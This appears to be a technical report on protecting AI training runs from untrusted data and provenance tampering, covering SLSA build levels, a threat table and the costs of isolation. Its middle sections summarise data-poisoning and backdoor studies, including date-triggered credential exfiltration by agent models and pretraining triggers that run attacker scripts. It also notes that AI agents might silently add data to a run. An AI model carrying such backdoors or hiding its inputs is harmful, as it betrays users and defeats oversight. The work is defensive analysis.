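# Protecting model training from untrusted data and provenance tampering without full sandboxing

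## Training, provenance and the problem to be solved

To train a machine-learning model, a program reads large amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, until the model's outputs are close to the desired ones. A model's provenance is the record of what data, code and earlier models went into it, what system produced it, and how. Software engineers already use provenance records to detect tampering with ordinary programs. Doing the same for AI models is harder because a record made during training can easily be incomplete or false.

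People need such a record because they cannot recover a model's history from the model itself. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), compares models to programs that resist reverse engineering. Engineers can take an ordinary program apart to work out what it does, but they can only watch a model's behavior on a small fraction of the possible inputs. If someone slipped bad data into the training, inspecting the weights will probably not reveal it.

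### Training as a build

In software development, a build turns source code into a finished program. More generally, a build takes artifacts and parameters, such as configuration settings, and produces new artifacts. An artifact is a fixed set of bits, such as a dataset file, a program or a model.

The inputs to training are datasets, the code that defines the model, a software framework such as PyTorch and, very often, the weights of an earlier model that the developers want to adapt (fine-tuning). The output is a new set of weights. A run is one execution of a training job, from launch to final weights, including any restarts. During the run, the job saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state that allow it to resume after a failure.

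A finished model is usually the result of several builds, which are steps that turn one artifact into another, such as cleaning a dataset or compressing a trained model to run on a phone. Chaudhuri and colleagues want a record of each build, including the training of any borrowed model, because a flaw in an early artifact carries over into everything made from it.

Changes to training data are harder to track and review than changes to code. Programmers keep code in version control systems that log every change, and colleagues commonly review the changes. Tools for datasets are less mature, and a dataset's contents may change through cleaning or copying while its name and version number stay the same. Reviewing a very large dataset by hand after each change may be infeasible.

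### What a provenance record contains

Provenance records depend on two pieces of cryptography, digests and digital signatures. A digest is a short fingerprint of an artifact. The common method SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and altering one bit of the file practically always changes the digest. The holder of a secret key computes a digital signature from a document and the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, such as a signed provenance record.

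A signature on the model file alone proves much less. In April 2025 Google (2025) and its partners released a stable version of a model-signing tool that lets users verify that the model they run is exactly the one its developers made. Signing protects the file on its way to the user, but it doesn't show what the training run read. Google (2023) had already listed a compromised training process among the attacks that model signing does not cover but that provenance might cover.

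The example below follows the format of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), a public standard that grades how far one can trust a provenance record. Google derived it in 2021 from its internal controls and then donated it to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Suppose a company fine-tunes an existing model on transcripts from its customer-support desk. With invented names, shortened digests and a simplified layout, the record might look like this:

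```
subject
    support-model, final weights      sha256: 9c41...e07a

builder
    id: examplecorp-training-platform

externalParameters
    repository: support-trainer
    branch:     main
    config:     finetune-march

resolvedDependencies
    support-trainer source code       commit: 7d20...51bc
    base-model weights                sha256: 44fa...8d13
    support-transcripts, version 12   sha256: b81e...60f9
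    training container image          sha256: 0a7c...f2e4
```

The subject of the provenance record is the output, identified by its digest. A user who downloads the weights computes their digest and compares it with the one in the record. If the two differ, the record describes a different file.

The builder is the platform that carried out the run. Its identifier stands for everything a reader of the record has to trust: the platform's software, its hardware and the people who operate it.

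External parameters are the settings chosen by whoever launched the run. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so the verifier has to compare the values in the record with the expected ones. For example, the verifier would have reason to reject the model if the record listed the branch "test" instead of the expected "main".

Resolved dependencies are the artifacts that the run fetched, at the start or later, ideally each listed with its digest. For a model, these include the training data. Chaudhuri and colleagues considered it an open question how finely to describe that data. A record could give only a dataset's name, or it could commit cryptographically to every example, which would let someone check later whether a particular text was used in training. The second option takes more space and work.

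The last field is also the least reliable. SLSA's highest current build level requires a complete list of external parameters, but only "best effort" for resolved dependencies. If the run in the example had also read a collection of undeclared forum posts, the record could look the same as it does above and still meet that level.

### Who writes the record

The gap follows from how the standard divides the work. In SLSA's *Build* terminology, the tenant is the person or program that launches a run, and the standard treats the tenant as untrusted. The tenant passes the external parameters to the control plane, the part of the platform that starts runs and writes provenance, which the tenant does not control. The control plane fetches a first set of dependencies, prepares a build environment and starts the job there. For a large model, the build environment is all the machines that run the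 training steps.

From then on, the tenant's own code controls what happens. It can take arbitrary steps, including fetching further dependencies, and the control plane does not necessarily observe them. The control plane can attest to what it fetched itself, but for the rest it may have to rely on the tenant's code to report accurately. SLSA recommends that platforms document which fields of the record come from the tenant without verification.

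The levels of SLSA's *Build* track grade the platform:

- Level 1: a provenance record exists, which helps to catch mistakes but is trivial to forge.
- Level 2: a hosted platform generates and signs the record, which exposes tampering after the build.
- Level 3: the platform is hardened, with runs kept apart and the signing key out of the tenant's reach, which protects against tampering during the build.

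*AIBoMGen* (2026) applies the same division of labor in an open-source training platform that acts as a neutral observer of each job. The platform captures the input files, configuration, software environment and outputs, computes their digests and issues a signed attestation, so the record does not depend on the training code being trustworthy. Such attestation does not yet seem to be common practice. The abstract of an October 2026 conference talk, published by OpenSSF (2026), describes AI models as still outside established provenance frameworks such as SLSA.

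### Google's question

Chaudhuri and colleagues want the industry to find consensus on several open questions, including how to protect training against "consuming untrusted sources or tampering with provenance before it's been signed". They say full sandboxing seems difficult and costly, and ask whether there are alternatives. Full sandboxing here means running the whole job in an environment that shields it from outside influence, blocks undeclared inputs and records every input and output.

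The problem combines two separate dangers, untrusted data and provenance tampering. In the example, the first occurs when the run reads the undeclared forum posts. The second occurs when the platform records the forum posts correctly but someone deletes that line before the platform signs the record. The signature is valid in both cases because it shows only that the record has not changed since it was signed.

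Sandboxing is routine for ordinary software, where hosted build services follow a script and builds are short and inexpensive to repeat. Training often relies on specialized hardware, which complicates the usual sandboxing techniques. It may also consist of improvised steps across several systems, with no central configuration that lists them. Because runs are long and expensive, many training libraries let engineers add new data or code to a running job. A sandbox would have to block or monitor each of these inputs, which engineers have good reasons to use.

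The paper describes three ways to record what a run used. All of them assume that every model and dataset has a unique identifier and that its versions never change.

The most direct approach is explicit provenance logging. Engineers add code to the libraries that training programs use to load data and save checkpoints, so that each use is logged. But a program can read or write a dataset in many ways, and a script that opens a file through another library isn't logged. The script's author may have done this without meaning any harm.

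Infrastructure log harvesting mines low-level storage logs, which record every file access regardless of which library the program used. These logs are often hard to relate accurately to models and datasets. For example, an entry might show that job 58213 read a certain storage object, but someone still has to establish that the object belonged to version 12 of the support transcripts.

Chaudhuri and colleagues regard the execution sandbox as the ideal. Each job lists its inputs and outputs, and the sandbox blocks access to anything else and records what the job uses. It is the only one of the three methods that can stop a bad read as well as record it. However, it works only if the organization requires every team to run its training and data preparation inside the sandbox.

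The authors described log harvesting as still under study. In a footnote to their question (the paper's twelfth), they considered using the logs of dataset storage systems as a "supplementary mechanism" for filling out a provenance document, to reduce the burden of sandboxing. Elsewhere they said that Google was exploring how to harvest provenance from its existing data-access logs so that it wouldn't rely solely on AI platforms for the full list of ingredients.

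The modest wording seems right, because the proposal addresses one half of the question much better than the other. Storage logs can reveal that a run read the forum posts, but only afterwards. They do not protect the record while the platform generates it, which the footnote gives as the reason for sandboxing. If someone edits the record before signing, the logs help only indirectly, by providing a second account to compare it with, and only if that person cannot edit the logs too.

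### What Google has published since

Google has described a working version of the logging, but not of the last step, which would turn the logs into signed provenance. The main source, *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data* (Novak, Deutscher and colleagues, September 2025), reports that Google's processing and storage systems send events to central logs whenever a job reads or writes data. Each event includes identifiers for the job and the storage location, the action, and some privacy and security metadata. As in 2024, the identifiers mean little by themselves, so Google has to map them to their meanings and combine them with descriptions that engineers supply.

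The same paper reports that Google's policy checks require training systems to declare all their inputs and outputs before processing starts. Google therefore appears to have two records it could compare, a declaration made before the run and a log of the reads made during it. Novak and colleagues recommend using the observed history as a verification step, but stress that it covers only what has already happened. They do not use the term log harvesting or mention SLSA or signed provenance records. They are concerned with whether Google is allowed to use the data for a given purpose, not with proving a model's origin to a skeptical outsider.

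Later publications do not show whether anyone has built the log-based method. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, restated the 2024 paper's advice for Google Cloud's readers, including the difficulty that long, resource-intensive training poses for SLSA, but did not mention an implementation. Messenger (2026), in *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE*, announced the most similar tool in July 2026. It monitors a computing cluster and automatically lists the AI components it finds, including training jobs. However, it uses container images, environment variables and command lines, not storage logs, so it cannot directly observe which files a job reads. Google's *Latest Insights*, the company's own list of its AI security publications up to October 2026, has no title on log harvesting. Google may well have built the method internally, but it has not announced a result that others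 could copy or test.

### What a provenance record cannot show

Even a complete and untampered record doesn't show whether the data is good. SLSA's documentation compares a list of software components to a food ingredient label, and SLSA itself to the handling rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. The standard explicitly excludes code quality, producers who intentionally make malicious software, and the trustworthiness of each dependency, which must be assessed separately. Chaudhuri and colleagues also leave out the quality of a model's behavior.

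This is a serious limit for training data. An attacker can plant harmful examples in public web pages before anyone collects them, and the resulting dataset then has a correct digest and a true entry in the record. In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, another Google paper, Grzelak, Olive and Pande note that such poisoning can be hard to detect because training datasets are large and much of their data comes from public sources. Once someone finds that version 12 of a dataset is bad, they can use accurate records to identify the models trained on it. Deciding beforehand whether to trust version 12 is a separate task, and Grzelak and colleagues advise organizations to track explicitly how much they trust each dataset.

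## List the ways bad data and false records can arise

How far to trust a dataset or a provenance record depends on who could have altered it. Five kinds of attacker, sorted by the access they hold, account for most of the ways to corrupt a training run or its record:

- Web publishers control text or images that someone may later collect for a dataset. They include site owners, Wikipedia editors and people who leave comments. They have no access to the training platform.
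- Dataset maintainers assemble a dataset and distribute it. The publisher of a base model is in a similar position, and so are contractors who write or label training examples.
- Other tenants run their own jobs on the same platform and may share storage or caches with the run under attack.
- Insiders who may launch runs, and AI agents with the same permission, choose the code, the settings and often the data.
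- Platform administrators control the machines, the logs and the software that writes and signs provenance.

An outsider who steals an account gains an insider's access. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that an outsider who takes over a developer's workstation can use that developer's privileges to tamper with code and data. Some of the same failures can happen without an attacker. An engineer may add a dataset to a running job to improve the results, or an AI agent may add one to finish its task. If they don't declare the addition, the record is as wrong as it would be after deliberate tampering.

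### Three ways for bad data to get in

A training run may read a source that nobody declared. A declared source may change after someone has approved it, or it may stay unchanged but contain poisoned data from the start. Each case needs its own defense, because dealing with one may not protect against the other two.

In the support-model example, the run makes an undeclared read when its script opens the collection of forum posts. Any insider or AI agent with permission to launch the run can cause this, because the tenant's code decides which files to open. If the posts are in the company's own storage, the storage system can log the read. A reviewer would then find no matching entry in the input manifest, which lists every artifact version the run may read and is fixed before the run starts. If the script downloads the posts from the web instead, the download may appear only in network records.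 An insider could also pack the posts into the training container image. The image is a declared artifact and its digest would be correct, so neither the logs nor the manifest would reveal the extra data.

The clearest evidence on sources that change after approval comes from image datasets. Many large ones are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainer collected the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could exploit this delay by buying expired domain names and serving different images at the old addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different data at the same address.

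By buying expired domains, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets studied for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains from each list and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a local copy of the data in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model assign a chosen image to the wrong category 60% of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the method and found no malicious case.

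After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to include SHA-256 digests of their images, and the researchers added an option to the most popular download tool to check them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no digests. Two of the oldest datasets had included digests before the warning, but most of the popular download scripts for them never checked the values.

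Checking digests also discards usable data from the open web, because harmless changes such as resizing alter an image's digest just as an attack would. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. A strict check would have discarded more than 60% of the images still online.

Inside a company, a maintainer or an insider with write access can likewise replace files in version 12 of the support transcripts without changing the version number. The replacement can be detected only if someone computed a digest when the files were approved. Otherwise the platform will compute a digest of the altered files, and the record will accurately describe data that nobody reviewed. Pinned versions and digests are the standard remedy.

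Data can be poisoned before it is approved, and checks for later changes will not catch this. Carlini and colleagues showed one way this could happen with Wikipedia, which forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete snapshots twice a month. The snapshot program visited articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given page, and make a harmful edit just before then. Moderators might remove the edit from the live page an hour later, but the snapshot would keep it.

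The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from past editing records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as account bans and edit rate limits. They suggested visiting the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a while so that trusted moderators could correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organization that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

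A base model can also be poisoned before approval. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest publisher and fine-tuned two models that work as software agents. The models behaved normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, they also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server on at least 99.6% of requests, and never mentioned it in their replies. The larger model averaged about the same score as the original across 18 benchmarks. If a company built on such a model, its provenance record would list the base-model weights with the correct digest, and nothing in the record would look wrong.

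### How much poison an attack needs

Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. In a very large dataset that is an enormous amount of text, so attacks should have become harder to carry out and easier to notice as datasets grew.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, challenged the assumption. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and tried to give each one a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase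 and several hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared in its input, and then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They treated a rise of 50 after the trigger as a sign of noticeable damage, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

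Other experiments in the study gave a similar result. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning tests, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

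Inspecting a random sample is nearly useless when very few documents are poisoned. Suppose a corpus has 250 million documents and 250 of them are poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

But 250 is not a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviors need more data. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, though further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor.

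Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent respond to a trigger by running a command that downloads and executes an attacker's script. Many of the poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine software change, and stated that the trigger calls for this command.

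The backdoor survived when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training text. The 4-billion-parameter agent had 32 attempts at each test request. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the agent issued the harmful command at least once on 92.7% of requests, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. On a single attempt, the rates were about 51% and 2%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, and the attack succeeded more often on larger models.

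However, 0.1% of this training text was roughly 500,000 documents, judging by the paper's figure of 50,000 for 0.01%. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered three model sizes.

The low-dose results come from single runs and are noisy. They also don't fit the rule that only the number of poisoned documents matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the final success rate was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on more clean text. More runs are needed to tell whether dilution by clean text caused the difference.

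Fine-tuning seems to require far fewer examples. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. The backdoor never formed with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, even when these made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. If those figures carried over to the support-desk company, an insider would have to slip in about a thousand false transcripts. The threshold can be much lower for other behaviors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which used input length as the trigger, achieved an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned samples.

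An attacker who merely wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different calculation. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports an approximate power law for the damage:

Δ(ε) ≈ C ε^a

Here ε is the share of training tokens that the attacker has corrupted, Δ is the relative increase in the model's perplexity on clean text, and C and a are numbers fitted to the experiments, which change as training goes on. Because the damage depends on the share of corrupted tokens, adding clean data reduces it. For backdoors, however, a defender should not count on dilution, and no published number sets a limit below which an undeclared read is safe to ignore.

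### Whether outsiders can plant enough

An insider who can add files to a dataset has little trouble reaching these amounts. A web publisher has to get poison past the collectors and their filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for someone who posts automated comments on many websites. They found comment systems on 3.4% of the pages in a sample of 181,857 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that prepare text for training. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

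0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated tools. They based the estimate on one openly published filtering process and did not test it on live websites. Bot defenses could lower the attacker's odds.

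The comparison with the 250-document study also favors the attacker. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in that study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain much less poisoned text than 250 documents. The comment route looks even less suitable for the strong command-running backdoor, because placing 500,000 documents at the same success rate would take nearly 400 million attempts.

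Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments to see whether the models' answers would favor one brand over another. They did, but in the larger models, of about 700 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained after clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models retaining more of the backdoor. The difference may come from what the attackers planted. A brand preference affects many ordinary answers, so fine-tuning can shift it, but clean data may never contradict a rule about a specific trigger. On current evidence, web publishers are a realistic threat for simple backdoors, and insiders and dataset suppliers are the greater concern for complex ones.

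### How a record becomes false before signing

A record can be false even when the data is harmless, or an attacker may falsify it to hide bad data. The simplest method is to leave an input off the list, which anyone who launches a run can do if the platform relies on the job to report its own inputs. The insider's script, for example, reads the forum posts but doesn't list them. An AI agent that writes its own training scripts could make the same omission by accident. The storage logs may still show that the script read the data, but without them there is no trace of it.

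A platform administrator can also tamper with the second account. The administrator could delete a log entry or, less conspicuously, switch off logging for an hour or alter the table that links storage locations to dataset names, so that a genuine entry appears to refer to approved data. These actions may leave a gap in the log or an entry in a separate log of administrators' activity. A copy of the original log would also expose them if the administrator cannot change the copy.

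Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that on shared systems an attacker could also make an interrupted job load a corrupted checkpoint when it restarts. Another tenant or an insider could do this with write access to the checkpoint folder. The record would then list all the approved inputs, even though part of the final weights came from somewhere else. With similar access, an insider could overwrite some of the finished weights before the platform computes their digest.

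Comparing the checkpoint's digests from when the job saved it and when the job loaded it would reveal the swap. The signing library that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe can sign every checkpoint, but this is off by default because checkpoints can be huge and signing them causes delays.

Caches have a similar weakness. Platforms cache software packages and prepared datasets so that each run does not have to fetch or process them again. If another tenant can write to a shared cache, that tenant can replace a copy, and the next run will use the replacement while its record lists the original. The replacement's digest would differ from the original's, but the platform would notice only if it checked the copy every time it read it. The storage system may also have logged the write. In ordinary software, attackers have already targeted the steps that come before signing, as in the May 2026 attack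 on TanStack, a family of open-source web libraries.

A thief with the platform's signing identity can write and sign a record for a run that never took place, and the signature will pass every check. SLSA lists a real attack on the software company Codecov, in which someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the company's program. According to SLSA, provenance would have exposed the file because it did not come from the expected build process. That check fails if the attacker can also sign as the build platform. The remaining clue would be a signature with no corresponding run in the platform's job history.

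An attacker has the most power when they control the platform itself, through an administrator's account or a break-in. SLSA gives the example of SolarWinds, a maker of network software. Intruders compromised its build platform and installed a program that added malicious behavior during each build. An attacker with this much control can alter the inputs, the logs and the record so that they all match. Evidence from the platform may then show nothing wrong, and only something outside the attacker's control could reveal the tampering, such as a log copy held elsewhere or a repeat of part of the training on other machines.

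### Threats and defenses

The table matches each threat with the attackers most likely to have the access it requires. The traces exist only if someone set up the relevant log or digest in advance.

| Threat | Who could do it | Trace | Defenses that can address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run reads undeclared data in company storage | Insider or AI agent that launches runs | Logged read with no match in the input manifest | Blocking undeclared reads; comparing logs with the manifest |
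| Run downloads undeclared data from the web | Insider or AI agent that launches runs | Network records | Removing or restricting network access |
| Insider hides data inside declared code or a container image | Insider or AI agent that launches runs | Only the contents of the code or image | Review of code and images; building images from reviewed sources |
| Declared source changes after approval | Web publisher, dataset maintainer, insider with write access | Digest differs from the approved one | Pinned versions and digests |
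| Declared source contains poison before approval | Web publisher, dataset maintainer, labeling contractor | None in the record | Choice of sources; screening of data; tests of the model; monitoring of its actions |
| Base model contains a backdoor | Publisher of the base model | None in the new model's record | Provenance for the base model; tests of its behavior; monitoring of its actions |
| Job leaves inputs off its own list | Insider or AI agent that launches runs | Storage logs contain reads that the record lacks | Provenance written by the control plane; comparison with logs |
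| Someone edits logs or the table that interprets them | Platform administrator | Gap in the log, or mismatch with a separate copy | Log copies outside the administrator's control |
| Someone swaps a checkpoint or overwrites weights | Another tenant, insider with write access | Digest changes between saving and loading | Isolation; signed checkpoints |
| Someone poisons a shared cache | Another tenant | Cached copy's digest differs from the original's | Separate caches; a digest check at every read |
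| Someone steals the signing identity | Platform administrator, outside intruder | Signature with no matching run | Keys out of the tenant's reach; short-lived keys; a public log of signatures |
| Attacker controls the whole platform | Platform administrator, outside intruder | Possibly none on the platform | Hardening of the platform; evidence held elsewhere; independent checks of the training |

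## Decide how much isolation to pay for

Isolation is the main defense against other tenants, who might poison a shared cache or swap a checkpoint, and against anyone trying to get the signing key. It does little to stop an insider's own script from opening the wrong dataset. Some isolation measures take only engineering work, while others lengthen training by 10% or more, so it helps to know what each one stops before adopting it.

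The usual target is SLSA's Build Level 3, which is for hardened platforms. SLSA says this level is meant for most software releases but "usually requires significant changes to existing build platforms".

### Level 3 on a training cluster

SLSA Level 3 requires that tenants cannot forge provenance and that each run is free of outside influence it did not request. SLSA lists five guarantees a platform must make. They fit ordinary software builds most easily and take some interpretation to apply to a training cluster.

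**Jobs cannot access signing secrets.** The signing key must be in a secure management system that only the platform's own service account can use. The machines that run the tenant's steps must have no access to it, and in training that includes every host that runs the training script. A separate service has to sign the record, and the credentials a job uses to save its checkpoints must not also let it request a signature. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, suggests checking whether an attacker who fully compromises a job can still produce a trusted attestation, as they could if the job signed its own output.

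The control plane must also generate or verify the contents of the record. SLSA makes an exception for the names and digests of the outputs, which the tenant may supply. A training job can therefore compute the digest of its own final weights, which is convenient when the weights take up hundreds of gigabytes.

**Overlapping runs cannot influence one another.** SLSA's example is a build that alters the memory of another build on the same machine. Two small fine-tuning jobs may well share a machine. A large run usually fills whole hosts and contacts other runs through the network and shared storage, so other tenants must not be able to write to its checkpoint folder or send data to its processors. The rule applies even between runs of the same project, so a folder the whole team can write to is a problem.

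**Each run starts in a fresh environment.** Nothing left by an earlier run may affect a later one. The platform has to start the hosts from a known image and clear their local disks, although engineers often prefer to keep datasets there to avoid copying them again. A fresh host does not help if a restarted run loads a tampered checkpoint. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that an insider could force such a restart.

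**No run can poison another's cache.** SLSA requires a build's output to be identical whether or not it uses the cache. That is hard to test in training, where two untampered runs may produce slightly different weights. It is more practical to give runs read-only caches, or to check the digest of each cached item before use. This applies to prepared datasets and compiled accelerator code as well as software packages.

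**The platform must record all remote influence.** Training platforms often provide remote shells, notebooks and control panels for changing settings. At Level 3, the platform must either close any service that lets people influence a run from outside while the run is in progress, or record every such interaction as an external parameter.

These guarantees assume that the platform itself has not been compromised, for example by a malicious administrator. SLSA states that Level 3 does not cover such a compromise, but it gives customers questions to ask, such as roughly how many employees have privileged access and whether a second person has to approve the use of that access.

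### Isolated does not mean hermetic

Level 3 makes the record hard to forge, but it requires only a best effort at listing dependencies and lets the run use the network freely. A Level 3 record may therefore omit a dataset that affected the model. The support-desk company's script can download the forum posts without breaking any isolation rule, because the run itself requested the download.

The same gap exists for data that arrives in the middle of a run. If the script checks a folder every hour and trains on whatever it finds there, that also counts as influence the run requested. SLSA also allows a run to call a remote service outside the platform's trust boundary. A job could use such a service to generate synthetic training examples, and the record might not show this.

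A hermetic run cannot fetch anything beyond its declared inputs. Isolation is a separate property that keeps other people from interfering with the run, and a platform can provide either one without the other. For example, a job with no network access can still be attacked if another tenant can write to its cache.

The first draft of SLSA had a Level 4 that required hermetic builds, pinned dependencies and a complete list of dependencies in the provenance. It also required reproducible builds, so that another platform could repeat the work and compare the result. The current version has no Level 4, and SLSA says only that a future one might include these requirements. One obstacle is that hermetic builds need substantial changes to each build as well as to the platform.

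Full sandboxing is therefore closer to the abandoned Level 4 than to Level 3. A customer who receives a model with a Level 3 record should ask separately how the platform determined which data the run read, for example from storage logs.

### Why training strains isolation

Hardware is part of the problem. Chaudhuri and colleagues want reusable training programs that the tenant (the person launching the run) cannot alter, so that provenance stays out of the tenant's control. Unlike most ordinary build services, these programs have to support accelerators, the specialized chips, usually GPUs, that do most of the computation.

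The links between hosts are a harder problem. A large model trains on many hosts, and their GPUs constantly exchange results. Many clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA) for this. Alibaba Cloud's *Use RDMA networks for Pods on Lingjun nodes* explains that RDMA bypasses the operating system and moves data straight into another computer's memory. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes a related method, GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the host's main memory.

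Many software sandboxes work by intercepting a program's requests to the operating system. They can control how the program sets up an RDMA connection, but the data sent over that connection bypasses the sandbox, so the cluster has to enforce the separation in its network cards and switches. Alibaba's documentation describes a mode in which a container uses the host's network directly, which is simple to set up but removes one layer of separation.

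The length of a training run adds to the difficulty. An ordinary build may finish in minutes, and the platform can update its isolation software before the next one. If engineers learn of a serious flaw on day 12 of a 30-day run, they have to interrupt the run or leave the flaw in place for another 18 days. SLSA's questions for platform operators include how long a compromised build environment could stay active, and for a large training run the answer may be weeks. Hardware failures during those weeks also cause restarts, and at each one engineers need to check again that the checkpoint is genuine.

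Giving up the habit of adding data or code to a running job may be cheaper than it seems, even though that habit looks like the strongest objection to a sealed environment. Engineers could instead save a checkpoint, stop the job, declare the new input and resume. If this wastes an hour of a 30-day run that costs $10 million, the loss is about $14,000. Ten changes would cost about $140,000, or 1.4% of the budget. Getting every team to change how it works is probably the larger burden.

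### Containers and virtual machines

Most training jobs run in containers, which package a program with the software it needs but share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let a job break out of its container and reach the host. OWASP warns in its slides that "container isolation is not platform isolation", and mentions leftover data and tenants sharing a machine as weaknesses.

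One remedy is to put a second kernel between the container and the host. Google's gVisor is such a kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's requests itself. According to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), gVisor isolates less strongly than a full virtual machine and supports fewer programs than standard containers. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor slowed sequential file reads by roughly 20 to 40% and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection.

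Those figures are weak evidence about training on GPUs. Slower reads may not delay training if the job loads its next batch of data while the GPUs work on the current one, but they slow the whole run if the GPUs already wait for data. An organization considering gVisor would have to time its own job.

A virtual machine gives each tenant a separate operating system and kernel. Kata Containers, for example, runs each container in its own small virtual machine. The containers take longer to start, but the delay hardly matters in a run of several days. For training, the platform usually gives the virtual machine direct access to the GPUs, known as passthrough, so that GPU work does not go through an extra layer of software.

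*MaLV-OS* (Bitchebe and Balmau, 2025) compared passthrough with the same physical server running without virtualization. Both setups had the same number of CPU cores and the same amount of memory, and trained three models on one to eight GPUs. Training took 13% longer on average in the virtual machine. The largest slowdown was 37%, on eight GPUs, for a model that outlines kidney tumors in medical scans. Its images need heavy preparation on the CPU, where virtualization slows the work, and faster GPUs make that delay more noticeable.

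*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports a smaller loss on IBM's own cluster, generally less than 5% for distributed training jobs in virtual machines with direct access to GPUs. IBM had tuned the machines for such jobs, including how they handled memory and network cards. Tuning seems to matter a lot. In *Performance analysis of mdx II* (2025), a test without GPUs, a virtual machine computed about as fast as a comparable physical server but moved data through memory 22% more slowly. The researchers attributed the slowdown partly to a missing setting that ties virtual processors to physical ones.

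For a language model, the IBM figure is probably the better guide. Developers can convert text to tokens before the run, so the processor has much less preparation to do than it does with medical images. But Bitchebe and Balmau used V100 GPUs, which were already old, and expected the gap to grow on newer ones. They also tested only one server and no large language models.

Separating tenants on the network appears to slow training only slightly. Alibaba Cloud (2026) reported that VXLAN, a common method of giving each tenant a private virtual network, reduced throughput by 1% when training on 1,000 GPUs. The company used this figure to argue for replacing VXLAN, so it had little reason to understate the loss. The figure does not include the effect of isolating the hosts.

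### Confidential computing

Virtual machines protect tenants from one another, but a host administrator can still read or change a virtual machine's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never has, and the hardware detects attempts to tamper with it. The GPU has its own protected mode, and data is encrypted when it moves between the processor and the GPU or between GPUs.

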